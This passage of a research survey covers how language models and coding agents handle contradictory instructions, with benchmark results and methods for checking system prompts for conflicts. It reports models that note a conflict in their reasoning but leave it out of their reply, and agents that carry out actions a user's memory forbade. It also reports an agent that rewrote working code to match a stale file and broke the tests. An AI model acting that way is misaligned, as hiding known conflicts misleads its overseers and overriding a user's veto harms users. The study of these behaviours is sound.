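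Llama 3.1 8B flagged 81% of the conflicting requests and 62% of the conflict-free ones, so it was only slightly more likely to report a conflict when there was one. In the persona study, it had the largest gap between direct checks, where it acknowledged the conflict nearly every time, and tasks, where it rarely did. The persona question is different and may suit the model better, but its near-perfect score on the direct checks deserves little weight until someone also asks it about compatible personas.

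Asking directly about a conflict makes it easier to recognise than it would be in deployment, even for the stronger models. The persona question identifies the two things to compare. In the yes/no task, the model must find the conflicting pair among the requirements of a 139-word request, which is harder but still much easier than searching a context file with dozens of rules. A more neutral test would be to ask the model to list any problems with its instructions, without mentioning conflicts, and to include some prompts with other kinds of problems and some with none.

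Even a well-controlled question can't show whether the model failed to notice the conflict earlier or noticed it and didn't say so, because the model may compare the requirements for the first time when it is asked.

### Where the outcome of a conflict is encoded

The probes that Zeng trained to predict which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would obey were linear, which means that they did very little work of their own. Each of the model's 32 layers produces a list of numbers for every token, and a probe read the list *h* for the last token before the reply. For each outcome *c* (the first instruction wins, the second wins or neither does), the probe multiplies the numbers in *h* by a set of learned weights *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. It predicts whichever outcome gets the highest total:

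predicted outcome = the *c* with the largest *w*꜀ · *h* + *b*꜀

Since the probe can only compute a weighted sum, its success suggests that the information is already in an easily readable form inside the model. Training a separate probe for each layer shows roughly where this happens. Zeng's scores rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off at about layer 10, less than a third of the way through the model. The outcome of the conflict therefore seems largely readable well before the last layers produce the first word.

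The score of 0.89 or more needs careful interpretation because Zeng pooled the three outcomes when calculating it, which raises a probe's score if it favours the most common outcome. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of replies obeyed one instruction and the rest divided evenly between the other two outcomes. A predictor that used only these proportions, and not the prompt, would score 0.85, so 0.5 may be far too low a baseline. The rise over the early layers is better evidence, since the mix of outcomes is the same at every layer. It still doesn't show that the model recognised a conflict, because every prompt contained one.

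Zeng also compared the contrast between system and user messages with three social contrasts, such as a chief executive's instruction against an intern's. The probe weights for the social contrasts resembled one another but pointed in a different direction from those for system and user. If the model has one general signal for contradictory instructions, these probes didn't detect it, though probes trained to predict which instruction wins might well miss it. Adding the difference between the two kinds of activity to the model as it ran didn't reliably strengthen the system message. In a small test, this addition shortened replies whether the system or the user had asked for a short one.

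Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, compared conflicting inputs with matched inputs in which the user's request agreed with the system instruction. This design comes closer to testing recognition, because half the inputs contain no conflict. They measured how the model's attention (how much each part of the text drew on each other part) changed between the two. The components whose attention changed most were concentrated in layers 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B.

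It still leaves an alternative explanation. Turning a compatible request into a conflicting one changes its wording, which will change attention somewhere even if the model never detects the conflict. A useful control would replace one compatible request with another and check whether attention changes in the same layers. The location of the changes also fits poorly with the idea that these layers detect the conflict first, since Zeng could largely predict the outcome in the same Llama model from around layer 10. The later layers might be carrying out a choice that earlier layers had mostly settled. This is a guess, because the two studies used different prompts and measures.

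The internal difference that Yang and colleagues found between conflicting and consistent evidence appeared in both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. The most recent large model in *ConInstruct* is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and the persona study covered only small and mid-size models. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a related problem, in which a document contradicts a correct answer the model would give without it. It used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept only questions that all five reliably answered correctly without the document.

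In a multiple-choice test, the models chose an answer and justified it in a few sentences. Only about a third of the replies flagged the contradiction. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, flagged it substantially more often in their reasoning traces than in their replies. In those extra cases, the model stated the conflict in its reasoning but left it out of its reply.

Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning. A trace that doesn't mention a conflict is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to recognise it. Luo and colleagues conclude that models usually follow a misleading document because they never recognise the conflict. They infer this from justifications that don't mention the conflict, but their trace results show that models sometimes recognise a conflict and leave it out of the justification.

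When the same models carried out more realistic tasks with the misleading documents, they flagged almost all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Raising the stakes, for example from personal notes to an official leaflet, made little difference to how often they flagged claims. If models treat contradictory instructions the same way, they will disclose conflicts least often where disclosure would help most, since both instructions in a real prompt usually look like sensible policy. Asking a model directly didn't always reveal more, because in some cases it rated a document as fully plausible when asked but objected when it had to use the document.

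These results concern facts rather than instructions, and the experiments used no system prompt. No published study seems to have tested whether the strongest models of 2026 recognise contradictory instructions in a controlled test and also given them the same conflicts as ordinary tasks. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it scores which instruction a model obeys. Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 95%, but a model can obey the right instruction without noticing the other.

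*ConInstruct* comes closest to showing a trend. In its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the problem in 32% of replies to requests with one or two conflicts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 45%. Newer models may raise conflicts even more often, but two models from one company are too few to tell. The test requests and code are public, so repeating the experiment on current models should be fairly easy. Moving the conflicts into the system prompt would make the results more informative about deployed systems, because the model would then have to decide whether to tell a user about a problem that only the developer can fix.

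## Experiments on which instruction wins when an agent is at work

An agent that has to call one of two tools, or save a file in one of two folders, must choose which instruction to follow, whereas a chatbot can blend them. A short program can then tell from the agent's actions which one it followed. *Position, Role or Label?* uses this to study why agents follow one instruction over another. Its benchmark, WhoWins, contains 1,080 small scenarios, each with a task and up to five mutually exclusive instructions. In one scenario, the agent has to write a data record, and five sources each specify a different style for the field names, such as camelCase or snake_case. In others, the instructions conflict over which tool to call first, where to write a file, what order to run three steps in, or whether to carry out or decline an action.

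The researchers tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran each Qwen model with and without a reasoning trace, for 26 configurations in all, and collected 1,887,356 replies. They scored the replies with code, so the results don't depend on another language model's judgment.

### Separating position, role and label

An instruction in a system prompt differs from one in a user's message in several ways. It comes earlier in the input and has a different chat role, the technical marking that identifies a message as coming from the system, the user or a tool. It also tends to carry a label in words, such as "Operator policy for this deployment". If a model in an experiment follows the user's instruction instead of the system prompt's, any of these differences could be the reason.

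WhoWins keeps the text of each instruction fixed and changes how it reaches the model. To test position, it sends the same lines in both orders. To test role, it puts the operator's line either in the real system message or, with the same label, in an ordinary user message. It also compares putting two lines in one message with putting them in separate messages.

Most results are shares of decided replies, meaning replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions. For instructions A and B,

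share won by A = replies following A / (replies following A + replies following B).

The calculation excludes replies that did something other than the options, or did nothing. There are sometimes many of these. In the main experiment, gpt-oss-20b followed one of the options in only 46% of its usable replies.

### Order inside a message and between messages

The table shows how often the first of two conflicting lines won. Each range covers all the configurations in a model family.

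| Where the two lines were | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in one user message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| Both in the system message | 64–76% | 77–89% | 67–71% |
| In two separate user messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |

When both contradictory lines were in the same message, the agent followed the first one most of the time in every configuration. Splitting them across separate messages reduced how often it followed the first line by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in 16 of the 26 configurations it then followed the later line more often than the first.

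The result for the system message is the most relevant to deployed prompts, because two contradictory rules in a system prompt are in the same message. Context files grow mostly by addition, so a developer's newest rule may well come after the older rule it contradicts. On these models, the older rule would usually win. The developer would see the agent ignore the new rule and might repeat it in capital letters without looking for the older one. The result also conflicts with the tie-break that Zhang and colleagues chose for instructions of equal privilege, under which the later one should prevail.

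*ConInstruct* found the opposite, that the models it tested tended to follow the later of two contradictory requirements in one request. The two designs differ in several ways that could explain the difference in results.

One difference is the position of the task. In WhoWins's one-message test, both lines come before the task. *ConInstruct* added its contradictory requirement at the end of the request, where a reader could take it as a correction. There is some evidence that the task's position matters. When Qwen 3 received the lines in separate messages, the later line won 17 to 29 points less often if both lines came before the task than if the task came first or between them. But even with 29 points added, the later line's share in the one-message test would stay below half in seven of the ten Qwen 3 configurations, so the task's position is probably not the whole explanation.

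In its single-conflict requests, *ConInstruct* also always put the requirement that GPT-4o had written to create the conflict after the one it contradicted. If the added requirements were more specific or easier to satisfy, models would have favoured them in any position. WhoWins avoids this problem by sending its lines in both orders. Reversing the *ConInstruct* pairs would show how much of the preference for the later requirement comes from position. Distance might also contribute, since the lines in WhoWins are next to each other, whereas other requirements can separate a conflicting pair in *ConInstruct*. The models also differ, as WhoWins includes no Claude, Gemini or closed GPT models.

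### How much the system message protects

Under an instruction hierarchy, the operator's line in the system message should override a later line from the user, a tool or a saved note. The operator's line won 6% to 17% of these conflicts on Qwen 3, 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5, and 63% and 76% on the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which probably explains much of the difference, although the families also differ in chat format. If every usable reply that didn't follow the operator's line counts as a loss, the gpt-oss figures fall to 35% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger.

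In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's line did worse in the real system message than in a user message with the same label, by 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations. The system role may not be the cause. The chat formats put the tool definitions in the system or developer turn, so moving the operator's line also changes its position relative to them. In format tasks, which offer no task tools, the disadvantage didn't appear in any configuration.

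The prompts in these tests contained little besides one-line instructions. When the researchers embedded some of the lines in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, the operator's share fell by 15 to 30 points on gpt-oss, while on Qwen it rose in some cases and fell in others. The finding that order matters is more likely to hold for long deployed prompts than the exact rates are.

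Results for two instructions don't settle what happens with three or more, either. A standard theory of choice, by the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives each instruction *i* a strength *v*ᵢ and predicts that it wins within a set *S* with probability

P(*i* wins in *S*) = *v*ᵢ / (sum of *v*ⱼ over all *j* in *S*).

If each instruction won in proportion to its strength, instructions with strengths 3 and 1 would win 75% and 25% of the time. Adding another instruction with strength 1 would change the shares to 60%, 20% and 20%. If agents behaved this way, a developer could test instructions in pairs and calculate how often each would win in a larger group.

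The researchers fitted choice models of this kind to the two-way conflicts and used them to forecast conflicts between three and five instructions. Giving each source its own strength, in addition to the effect of order, improved the forecasts in 15 of the 26 configurations. Accounting for whether each line came before or after the task improved them in all 26. Even forecasts based on the recorded outcomes for the same sources in the same order were right about the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies. One test run is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will resolve the same conflict next time.

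The agents seldom mentioned a conflict to the user. The study's figure of at most 2.92% comes from fixed keyword patterns, so it misses unusual wording. It also leaves out replies that stopped to ask a question, though those don't necessarily disclose a conflict. The gpt-oss models took no action in about a fifth of their usable replies, most often because they asked for missing content. In one case, gpt-oss-120b asked the user for a saved note that was already in its input, which delayed the work without revealing the conflict.

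### A user's memory against a developer's skill

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* examines conflicts between a user's stored memory and a developer's skill, two sources with no agreed ranking. Its 52 scenarios fall into four types. In a factual conflict, for example, the memory gives one server address and the skill requires another. In a format conflict, the user likes one-sentence confirmations but the skill requires a 300-word report. Procedural conflicts concern how to do a job, and in permission conflicts the memory forbids an action that the skill requires.

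Neither source won consistently. Across the three models and four types of conflict, the models followed the skill in 28% to 97% of decided runs. Both extremes came from permission conflicts, where Llama-3.3-70B carried out the forbidden action in 97% of decided runs and GPT-OSS-20B did so in 28%.

The study ran every scenario with the memory and the skill in both orders. In factual and procedural conflicts, all three models followed the skill more often when it came second, nearer the user's task. Averaged over both orders, which removes the general preference for the skill, the later source's win rate was about 53% to 64%. Both sources were in the same part of the system context, so the WhoWins results would suggest an advantage for the first. Model choice can't fully explain this discrepancy, because GPT-OSS-20B was tested in both studies. In *Position, Role or Label?*, the second of two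 lines in its system-level message won 29% of the time, compared with about 54% for the later source here. The markup around the memory and the skill may have made them look more like separate messages, though this is a guess. GPT-OSS-20B also followed the skill in most of these conflicts whatever the order, which left little room for position to matter. In format conflicts, both Llama models followed the skill less often when it came second.

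Keyword rules classified 89% of the runs as proceeding silently. The rest either stopped and asked or named the conflict and proceeded. The true share of silent runs may be lower, because the rules could have missed runs that raised the conflict in other words.

The share of runs in which agents stopped and asked may overstate how often they disclosed a conflict, because the rules counted any request for confirmation without a tool call. For example, one memory of the kind used in the study prohibits migrating a database without the user's approval. An agent that asks for approval is obeying this memory, whether or not it has detected the conflicting instruction in the skill. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that usually withheld forbidden actions, accounts for 79 of the 82 runs in this category.

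To test whether developers can avoid the problem by stating which source takes priority, the researchers added a sentence giving skill documentation absolute precedence over memory. GPT-OSS-20B then carried out forbidden actions in 90% of permission conflicts, up from 28%, although the sentence mentions neither safety nor permissions. A developer who adds a similar sentence to settle disagreements about formatting could unintentionally remove a user's veto over irreversible actions. Even with the added sentence, Llama-3.1-8B followed the skill in only 41% of factual conflicts and 36% of procedural conflicts.

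Explicit priorities worked better on some models in WhoWins, which numbered two instructions by priority and used the same rule as Zhang and colleagues. Qwen3.5-122B obeyed this rule in 76% of decided replies without a reasoning trace and 95% with one. But no configuration obeyed it in at least 95% of all usable replies for any pair of priority levels.

### What people want an agent to tell them

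Whether an agent should mention a conflict depends partly on what the reader wants to know. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) examined a related conflict, in which a tool's output contradicts the model's own knowledge. Two annotators chose the best action in 100 scenarios without knowing which source was right. They generally preferred the assistant to point out the disagreement rather than silently choose a side. If neither source was correct, they preferred an explicit statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal.

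Annotators read 120 replies from five small models that had received incorrect tool output, and none acknowledged that the output conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The scoring was strict, since a reply had to refer to that knowledge to count. Under a looser standard on an earlier version of the benchmark, 11 of 118 replies qualified.

The evidence about preferences is limited because the two annotators also wrote the study. They judged as though the tool were a company's internal database, authoritative but fallible, where a warning about a possible error is obviously useful. Such a warning would be less useful to a customer of the refund assistant, who can't edit the shop's rules.

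Asking for disclosure also had a drawback. Varlamov and colleagues told models to state any discrepancy and to answer "UNKNOWN" if they couldn't tell which side was right. When the tool was right and the model's own answer was wrong, Llama 3.1 8B followed the tool 88% of the time without this instruction and only 24% of the time with it. Like the guiding prompt in *ConInstruct*, the instruction made the model cautious even where it should have gone ahead.

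### An agent that reports the conflict and follows the file anyway

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found an agent that did disclose a conflict almost every time. They built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specifies one convention and all the existing code follows another. For example, the file might specify a basic print command for progress messages while the code uses a logging system. The agent had to add a feature that required choosing between conflicting conventions four or five times. The researchers used 16 kinds of convention and put each option in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so a general preference for one option, such as logging, couldn't produce the result.

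Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. In those runs, 86.2% of its choices followed the file. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs, and 93.9% of its choices followed the file. Another model judged whether each reply mentioned a conflict, without being shown the agent or the condition.

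Claude Code settled a conflict and reported it in the same reply, so an agent can do both. But reporting a conflict doesn't ensure that the agent resolves it well. In one reply, Claude Code said that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the outdated file as correct and the working code as the mistake. A developer could still learn from this reply that either the file or the code needs changing.

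However, this conflict is between an instruction and evidence, not between two instructions. The code only shows what earlier programmers did, and new code that uses the print command satisfies the file completely. An agent might also find this mismatch easier to report, because listing files that break a rule is an ordinary part of reviewing code. Claude Code was also writing to someone who could edit the file, unlike an assistant that answers a customer. The difference between the two agents could come from their models or from the software around them, since the study didn't vary one while keeping the other fixed.

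Xu and Wu also tested a one-sentence fix in the user's own instruction file. It tells the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Because the fix includes an instruction to report inconsistencies, the improvement in Codex CLI's disclosure shows that the agent could find these conflicts when told to look, but not that it had noticed them before.

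They attribute the original behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, because the agent receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. The fix's success is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others, since any agent that follows instructions would probably obey a direct order to copy the existing code. Delivering the same stale line as tool output would test the explanation more directly.

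The fix also assumes that when the file and the code conflict, the file is wrong, as it was in all 40 projects. But a team sometimes writes a rule to move away from what the code does. Some of the rules that Ghimire and Damian checked may have been of this kind, since the code broke them from the start. In such projects, an agent with the added sentence might continue the practice that the team was trying to end. The file and the code did not agree in any of the 40 projects, so the study gives no rate of false alarms.

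### Whether contradictions make the work worse

The available studies don't quite test whether contradictory instructions in context files worsen an agent's work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) summarises an earlier evaluation by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, which ran agents on real Python tasks with and without context files. The files tended to reduce the share of tasks that agents completed, and they raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. The evaluation didn't separate the effects of different features of the files, so contradictions, length or unnecessary requirements could each be part of the reason.

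McMillan varied four features separately, including whether a second file contradicted the instruction under test. The instruction was for Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with a particular comment, supposedly for an audit system. The second file required comments to go above functions and "never inside the function body itself". Claude Code added the required comment to 63.7% of functions when there was no contradiction and 64.1% when there was. The experiment was large enough to almost certainly detect a drop of ten percentage points. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 19 times more likely if the contradiction had no effect than under the alternative the study considered.

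File length, the instruction's position in the file and the number of files made no detectable difference either. Compliance depended far more on the task. It was 71% when Claude Code built a new analytics page and 45% when it reorganised an existing layout.

This is good evidence that one contradiction didn't disturb one simple rule, but a sensible reader might not see the two files as contradictory. The audit rule applies only inside function bodies, where the other file bans comments, so it reads as an exception to the ban despite the word "never". Claude Code may have read the files that way. The result could be different for a pair such as the refund assistant's rules, where neither is clearly the exception.

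The study also counted comments but did not check whether the code worked, so an agent could add every comment and still fail the task, or the reverse. *Position, Role or Label?* comes slightly closer to measuring disruption. It increased the number of conflicts among eight instructions from one to three and checked how often the agent still acted on one of the conflicting options. That rate fell by 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model family, but with only ten sets of instructions, none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. For gpt-oss, the data are compatible with a drop of up to 18 points.

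Some runs in the stale-file experiment clearly damaged the project. Codex CLI rewrote existing modules to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs without the fix, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. In one of those 17, it replaced a data type that the tests needed to import. The other 143 runs without the fix, including all 80 by Claude Code, passed their tests, even though most of the new code followed conventions that the project had abandoned.

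## Checking deployed prompts against explicit rules

The experiments so far began with conflicts that the researchers had written or already knew about. A developer with a deployed prompt first has to find out whether it contains any. One option is a rule-based evaluator, which works outside the running model and compares the instructions with a fixed list of conflict types. Mason built one into *Arbiter*, called "directed evaluation", and applied it to the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code version 2.1.50.

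### From one long prompt to a list of pairs

Directed evaluation starts by splitting the prompt into contiguous blocks and labelling each one with a tier, category, modality and scope. The tier is the system, domain or application level. The category is the block's subject, such as identity, security, tool use or workflow. The modality is mandate, prohibition, guidance or information, and the scope lists the topics or tools the block governs. Claude Code's prompt had 56 blocks, which Mason labelled by hand.

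Five rules then define what counts as a fault. Two are short Python tests, one for priority markers and one for text repeated word for word. Two others use a language model, prompted with a template written for each rule, to check a pair of blocks for overlapping scope or an unresolved dependency. The fifth, for direct contradictions, uses both code and a model.

The 56 blocks form 1,540 distinct pairs, so applying all five rules to every pair would take 7,700 checks. Multiplying 56 × 56 × 5 gives 15,680, but that counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each block with itself. Arbiter uses the labels to discard most pairs before checking them. For instance, a rule can require that the two blocks share a scope, or that one is a mandate and the other a prohibition. For Claude Code, this left 100–200 relevant pairs.

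The filter saves nearly all the work, but Arbiter never checks a pair that the filter discards. It could easily discard the refund assistant's two rules. A labeller might give the language rule the scope "language" and the notice rule the scope "refunds", and might call both mandates. A filter that required a shared scope, or a mandate paired with a prohibition, would then discard the pair.

Mason describes the evaluation as exhaustive within its frame, because it always checks a pair of blocks if they share the relevant scope and a rule covers the fault. This guarantee depends on accurate labels, and it doesn't cover the verdict, which for three of the five rules comes at least partly from a language model.

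### Whether the TodoWrite ban is an exception

The most serious findings concern TodoWrite, Claude Code's to-do list tool. General passages in the prompt tell the agent to use it "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS", while the instructions for committing code and for opening pull requests (proposals to merge changes) include "NEVER use TodoWrite". This conflict passes the filter easily because it pairs a mandate with a prohibition on the same tool. Two passages promote the tool and two forbid it, so Mason counts four direct contradictions, one for each pair, though a developer would probably treat them as one problem.

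The apparent contradiction may not be a problem if the ban is an exception to the general rule. That reading is favoured by the fact that the ban would have no effect if the general rule always prevailed. "VERY frequently" is compatible with the ban, since an agent can use a tool very frequently without using it while committing. "ALWAYS" is harder to reconcile with the ban, but people often write "always" in rules that have exceptions.

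The exception reading therefore seems the better one, though a checker that takes the words literally has grounds to object.

Mason rates all four patterns as critical, meaning on his scale that they are structurally guaranteed to cause incorrect behaviour. But if the ban is an exception, the patterns need not cause any incorrect behaviour. McMillan's two rules about code comments had a similar structure, and Claude Code's compliance did not detectably change when the second rule contradicted the first.

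A checker could sort its findings by how the rules' scopes overlap, although no set of labels can establish what the writer meant. If the scope of a prohibition lies entirely inside the scope of a mandate, the checker could report a possible exception. If each rule also applies where the other doesn't, as with the refund rules, it could report a likely conflict. Mason proposes excluding specific workflows from the general mandate. This is worth doing whether the overlap is an intended exception or a conflict, because it takes only a few words and the model no longer has to infer the exception.

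### The 21 patterns and how far to trust them

| Type | Patterns | Example from Claude Code's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, but "NEVER use" it in commits |
| Scope overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places |
| Priority ambiguity | 2 | Guidance to do things in parallel sits beside a fixed order for commits |
| Implicit dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the file-editing tools, and a general policy bars the usual substitute |

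Most of these are not conflicts. The scope overlaps are mainly restatements, such as a ban on emoji that appears in both the tone section and a tool description. Mason rates 14 of the 21 patterns as minor.

At least nine of the patterns pair a general passage with a tool description. By version 2.1.71, Anthropic had moved many tool definitions out of the prompt's text and into a separate field that the software sends to the model with the prompt. A checker that reads only the prompt would have just one side of such a pair, so it needs everything the model receives to find these faults.

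Mason writes that 20 of the 21 patterns (95%) were statically detectable, meaning that a compiler checking for overlapping scope and opposed modality would catch them without a language model. His text and appendix give different exceptions. In the text, the exception is the pattern involving planning mode, where Claude Code can't use its file-editing tools. The general policy also forbids using Bash, the command line, for file operations, so the agent has no permitted way to change a file. The appendix marks this pattern as statically detectable, and its only exception is an overlap between the instruction to be concise and the overhead of TodoWrite. If neither pattern is statically detectable, the count falls to 19.

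The 95% is Mason's judgement about patterns in blocks he had already labelled by hand, not the success rate of a program. Much of the difficulty is in the labelling. A keyword search could label "NEVER use TodoWrite" as a prohibition on TodoWrite, but to see that a demand for short replies affects keeping a to-do list, somebody has to understand what keeping one involves.

Mason acknowledges that he did not measure the evaluator's precision or recall. He was the only labeller and applied the method to a single prompt. The 21 patterns are both the evaluator's result and the ground truth, so they can't be used to test its accuracy. A fair test would need a second person's independent labels, or a prompt in which somebody else had planted conflicts.

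*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) measured the precision of a similar check. The study examined context files from 100 popular code repositories for six common faults. To find conflicting instructions, the researchers gave each file to a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a description of the fault and some examples. This resembles Arbiter's model-based rules, except that the model received the whole file instead of a pair of blocks. The model flagged 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed a conflict in 16 of them, a precision of 57%. For three other faults, the same method reached 82% to 93%.

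In one confirmed case, a file gave "packages/ui/components" as the folder for components, then included an instruction to create new ones in "packages/components". Neither line contains "always" or "never", so a search for opposed keywords would have missed the contradiction. The researchers reviewed only what the model had flagged, so its recall is unknown.

Their figures for faults that occur together imply that 13 of the 16 files with a confirmed conflict had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 of all 100 files. This is consistent with contradictions accumulating as files grow, though a longer file also gives a model more text in which to find a conflict.

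### Three rules that conflict only together

Arbiter's directed evaluation compares blocks in pairs, so it can miss a conflict that needs three. Suppose a coding agent must write at most three lines, must write one line for each tool call, and must make at least four tool calls. If *L* is the number of lines and *n* the number of calls, the rules are

*L* ≤ 3, *L* ≥ *n*, *n* ≥ 4.

Making two calls and writing two lines satisfies the first two, four calls with three lines satisfies the first and third, and four calls with four lines satisfies the second and third. All three together require 4 ≤ *n* ≤ *L* ≤ 3, which is impossible.

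The system prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, contains something close to this. According to Mason, one rule requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, and another requires fewer than three lines of output. A model found this conflict during Arbiter's open-ended phase, since Mason didn't run the directed evaluation on Gemini CLI. The third condition comes from the user's task, which may need several calls, and not from the prompt.

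Mason considers it impossible to obey both rules in such a task, but a sentence before each call would fit if the limit applies to each message and not to the whole job. However, the second rule also bans "mechanical tool-use narration", which may exclude such sentences whatever their length.

Checking all the rules at once makes more sense than comparing blocks three or four at a time, because 56 blocks form 27,720 groups of three and 367,290 groups of four.

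### Asking a logic solver the right question

A logic solver is a program that takes statements in formal logic and searches for values of their variables that make all of them true. If such values exist, the statements are satisfiable. Some solvers, such as Z3, also handle arithmetic, so they could show immediately that the three rules about lines and calls cannot all be satisfied together.

When constraints contradict each other, many solvers can return an unsat core. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines this as a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together. For solvers without this feature, the paper approximates the core by removing constraints until the rest become satisfiable. If a prompt has dozens of rules, a core of three would let the developer find a contradiction by reading only those three.

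Conditional conflicts need more care. The refund assistant's rules can be written with four statements that are each either true or false:

- *d*: a refund is due
- *f*: the customer writes in a language other than English
- *n*: the reply contains the English notice
- *o*: the reply is entirely in the customer's language

The language rule is *o*. The notice rule is *d* → *n*, meaning that if a refund is due, the reply contains the notice. The solver also needs a fact that is in neither rule, that a reply can't contain the English notice and be entirely in another language. In symbols, *f*, *n* and *o* are never all true.

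The obvious query is whether both rules can hold. They can, whenever no refund is due and the assistant replies in the customer's language. This answer is correct but useless, because the rules are compatible in most conversations. The two rules and the added fact together imply that *d* and *f* are never both true. Read as a description of the world, this means that nobody who writes in Spanish is ever owed a refund.

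A useful query has to separate the situation, which the assistant doesn't control, from the reply, which it does. It should look for a situation in which every possible reply breaks a rule:

∃ *d*, *f* such that, for all possible *n*, *o*: not (*o* and (*d* → *n*)).

"Possible" here excludes replies that violate the added fact. The solver would return the situation in which *d* and *f* are both true, such as a refund owed to a customer who writes in Spanish. The four combinations of *n* and *o* show why no reply works:

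| Contains the English notice | Entirely in Spanish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Breaks the language rule |
| No | Yes | Breaks the notice rule |
| No | No | Breaks both rules |
| Yes | Yes | Impossible |

The developer can limit the same query to situations that can arise in the deployment. If the shop serves only customers who write in English, the developer adds "*f* is false" and the conflict disappears. The developer can also add an exception to the language rule and rerun the query to confirm that the exception removes the conflict.

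This query is generally harder to solve than the obvious one because it combines "there is a situation" with "for every reply". A program could instead check each situation in turn for a reply that obeys the rules, but the number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so twenty facts produce more than a million.

*MANTRA* (2026), which builds tests for tool-using agents, shows in a related setting how much the form of the query matters. It uses Z3 to look for inconsistencies between a set of compliance checks and a formal model of the tools. A specific query returns a sequence of steps that demonstrates the conflict. A broader query, which tests whether the checks could hold while the model does not, was too coarse because Z3 could satisfy it without isolating the actual disagreement. The method considers only sequences up to a fixed length, so it can miss a conflict that takes longer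 to arise.

Translating prompts into logic is probably a bigger obstacle than solving the resulting formulas. Without the added fact about English text in a Spanish reply, the solver would find no conflict, but a person reading the two rules supplies that fact without thinking. Other instructions have no obvious translation. "Be concise" could mean fifty words or two hundred, and the solver's result would depend on which number the developer chose.

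### Requirements, access policies and a current product

Engineers were checking written requirements for consistency long before system prompts existed. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a technique that automatically detects type errors, circular definitions, missing cases and nondeterminism in requirements written as tables. A missing case is a situation for which a table gives no outcome, and nondeterminism arises when a table allows more than one outcome in the same situation.

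*Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports that a mechanized analysis of this kind found errors in the requirements for the A-7, a military aircraft, in 1996. Two independent teams had already inspected those requirements by hand, which is a good reason not to rely on careful reading alone. But the A-7 requirements were already written in a precise notation, and system prompts are not.

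Lupu and Sloman (1999), in *Conflicts in Policy-Based Distributed Systems Management*, applied a similar idea to policies about who may or must do what in a computer system. Two policies can conflict when one permits a person to perform an action on an object and the other forbids it. Arbiter's labels for modality and scope allow much the same comparison. But an access policy normally states the person, action and object separately, while Arbiter has to extract such details from ordinary prose.

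Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that attempts this translation. Its Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to validate a model's answers against a policy that the customer defines. The product turns a document into logical rules and produces a quality report that lists rules that may conflict with each other (AWS, *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport*). In June, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced more tools for improving policies.

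According to AWS, the product also returns "IMPOSSIBLE" when the premises of a request contradict each other or when the policy contains conflicting rules. AWS warns that a policy with conflicting rules gives this result for every request. That description fits direct contradictions better than conditional ones. The refund rules can both hold in most conversations, so their conflict would presumably appear only if someone tested a refund for a customer who writes in another language.

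The product is mainly for checking answers, so a developer who checked a system prompt this way would be using it for a different purpose. The refund assistant might still be a reasonable candidate, since AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives product return rules as an example of a suitable domain. Claude Code's prompt covers several unrelated areas, and the same page advises against doing that in one policy. When errors occur, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* tells users to check the translation first, because the mathematics is usually correct.

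### What prompt linters can detect

Linting a prompt takes much less work than translating it into logic, but existing linters mostly look for faults other than contradictions. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for making agents more reliable, says that a static checker can flag missing placeholders, contradictory prompt sections and outputs in the wrong format. A program can find a missing placeholder by matching text, but finding a contradiction is much harder because it usually requires knowing what the sections mean.

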